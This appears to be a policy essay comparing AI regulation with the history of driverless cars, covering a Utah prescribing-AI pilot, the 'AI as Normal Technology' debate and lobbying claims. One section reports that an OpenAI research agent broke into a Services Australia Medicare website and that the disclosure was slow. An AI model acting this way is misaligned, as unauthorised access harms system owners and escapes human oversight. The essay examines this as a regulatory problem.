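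RAND's method for driverless cars gives a rough idea of how much the stages can show. If the AI makes no serious mistakes with the first 100 patients, Utah can be 95% confident that it makes them in fewer than 3% of cases. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to 0.6%, or about one case in 170. That limit would be far too high for a drug that can kill, but it is more reasonable for an acne cream. Patients' safety therefore depends in large part on the short list.

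A physician who approves prescriptions also has more time to catch a mistake than a safety driver does. Uber's driver had seconds, while a physician can take several minutes before anything reaches the patient. Complacency is still a danger, because a physician who has approved 90 sound prescriptions may read the next ten less carefully.

It is unclear whether Utah gave its permission late. The company calls the pilot a US first, so no other state has already let such an AI work, whereas Arizona allowed Waymo's cars while California was still writing its rules. The pilot's results will therefore have to show whether the company is ready.

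### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics website belonging to another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

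| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the website | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff found the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirmed the security flaw | 88 |
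| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety officials all knew | 92 |
| September 24 | The public knew | 97 |

OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure, and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported Anthony Albanese's anger at the delay. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

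The closest parallel to the OpenAI breach is Uber's test car. In both cases, a company tested an unfinished system among people who had not agreed to take part, and human supervision failed. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had not released the agent. Many states have separate rules for testing self-driving cars, but no state frontier AI law requires a company to get permission before letting an unreleased agent use the internet.

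A faster reporting rule would have only partly helped. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it wrote to Australia, so with a five-day deadline like the one for serious robotaxi crashes, the email would have arrived about 24 days sooner. But the company may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days. It found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack in July. A reporting duty works for cars because somebody notices the crash, but for AI agents the law would also have to require developers to look for incidents.

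The state laws might not have applied anyway, since they cover serious incidents and this one apparently hurt nobody. They also require reports to go to American officials, who would have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

Australia's government was also slow after the email arrived, taking nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office and all the responsible officials. In Liu's terms, most of the delay was observational, because the government could not respond to something it did not know about. It has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

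Existing law may cover the breach. Breaking into a government computer is a crime when a person does it, and the government said it would investigate whether OpenAI had broken the law. But computer crime laws usually depend on the intruder's intent, which is difficult to determine when the intruder is a program that nobody told to break in. California spent 14 years on the similar but simpler question of who gets the ticket when a driverless car runs a red light.

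### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think the history of self-driving cars is typical of how AI will enter dangerous work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and people's use of the products. They argue that methods can improve quickly, while useful products and their adoption take decades.

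They compare self-driving software with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving software also improves by repetition, because better cars can drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But a company can't test unsafe software over millions of miles of public road to find its mistakes, so each round of driving can be only slightly harder than the last. The process took over two decades. *Lab vs. Life* gives a minor example of a problem that only field trials reveal, in which Waymo cars gathered in a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another.

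They also have evidence from outside transport. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child welfare. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are often used to treat sepsis.

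Narayanan and Kapoor list regulation among several things that slow AI down, along with errors, habits and the need to reorganize work. They count some of that slowness as a benefit, and say governments "can and must regulate" new dangerous uses as they appear. Their example is the 2010 Flash Crash. Automated trading probably played a part in it, and regulators introduced new curbs afterward. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, observed that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

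Recent evidence on everyday use mostly supports them. Economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that firms set the pace of AI adoption and that use is "wide but shallow," according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). Lee Vinsel, a historian who has written a book on car regulation, found AI adoption so ordinary that he called it boring (Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

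### The reply from the speed of progress

Progress in 2026 is the best reason to doubt that AI will develop only as fast as self-driving cars did. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. Williams reports that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019, but has doubled every three to four months since 2024. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The same month, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

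For a regulator, how fast AI improves matters more than any single result. California's DMV finished its rules for driverless testing 39 months late, but the delay held up Waymo for a year at most, because the cars were slow to improve. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 860-fold in 39 months. AI that could complete five-hour tasks at the deadline would be able to complete tasks of about two working years when the rules arrived. The trend may well slow, but a regulator can't count on that.

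Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model that succeeds half the time is useful to a programmer, who can run the result and throw away the failures, but a car that succeeded half the time would be worthless. Human drivers kill someone about once in 80 million miles, and METR's measure doesn't show how soon an AI could be that reliable. Kapoor and colleagues add that AI does much worse at open-ended work than at tasks a computer can check. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

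The reply is harder to answer where physical trials don't slow development. AI research happens largely on computers, so developers can test an improvement without road trials. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," such as AI systems improving themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. A critic argues in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's impacts may be gradual at first, but that this would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

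The Medicare breach raises a different problem for the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's benefits and risks come when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agent broke into a government website without anyone having to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that letting an agent use the internet is already a kind of deployment, but a government that watched only for public releases would have missed this one.

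Both sides may therefore be right about different uses. AI in hospitals and on roads will probably spread at about the pace of robotaxis, because mistakes there can be serious and each trial takes time. But software that attacks other software can do damage on the day a laboratory builds it. Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, thinks the sceptics' best arguments concern the speed and scale of change, and do not show that those who expect enormous change are wrong about its direction.

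### Which lobbying claims the cars can test

The history of driverless cars bears on some of the claims in the fight over AI laws much more than on others.

| Claim | What happened with cars | Effect on the claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A patchwork of state laws will stop the technology | Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas under state rules | Weaker |
| Law always trails technology | Nevada, Germany and Britain passed laws before anyone had a service to regulate | Weaker |
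| Officials must understand a technology before they regulate it | NHTSA could have required crash reports long before anyone could test driving software | Weaker |
| Companies will disclose problems without a strict duty | Cruise left the dragging out of its reports even with one | Weaker |
| Old rules written for people block machines that work | NHTSA took a decade to get to sun visors | Stronger |
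| Officials can start with narrow permission and widen it | California and Arizona both did so | Stronger, if officials learn of failures |
| Any delay costs lives | Delay would have cost few lives while fleets were small | Depends on whether a working product is waiting |

The claim about old rules deserves more attention than either side gives it. Lobbyists for AI companies mostly attack new state laws on frontier models, but the history of self-driving cars suggests that old rules are the likelier obstacle, especially professional licensing laws that assume a human does the work. Removing such rules one at a time is slow, and agencies have little incentive to start before a company complains.

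The record on self-driving cars only partly supports leaving AI regulation to a patchwork of state laws. Waymo could adapt to each state as it arrived, but a badly written state rule on AI development could do damage far beyond that state. The record on cars is no guide to how likely that is, because no state could decide how Waymo built its software for the rest of the country.

The record on self-driving cars can't settle the claims about AI catastrophe. The worst failure of a single robotaxi injures a few people, and California could suspend a company's permits after one crash and let it fix the fault. People who worry about frontier models fear an accident that leaves no chance to do that, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Fifteen years of driverless cars include no accident of that size, so they offer no evidence that such an accident is likely or that governments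 could safely wait for one before regulating.

The argument about China has the same limitation. Engineering and money were the main obstacles for American driverless cars, and the frontier AI laws are lighter than anything Waymo faced in California. Frazier and Thierer may still be right that slow rules can make a country lose its lead.
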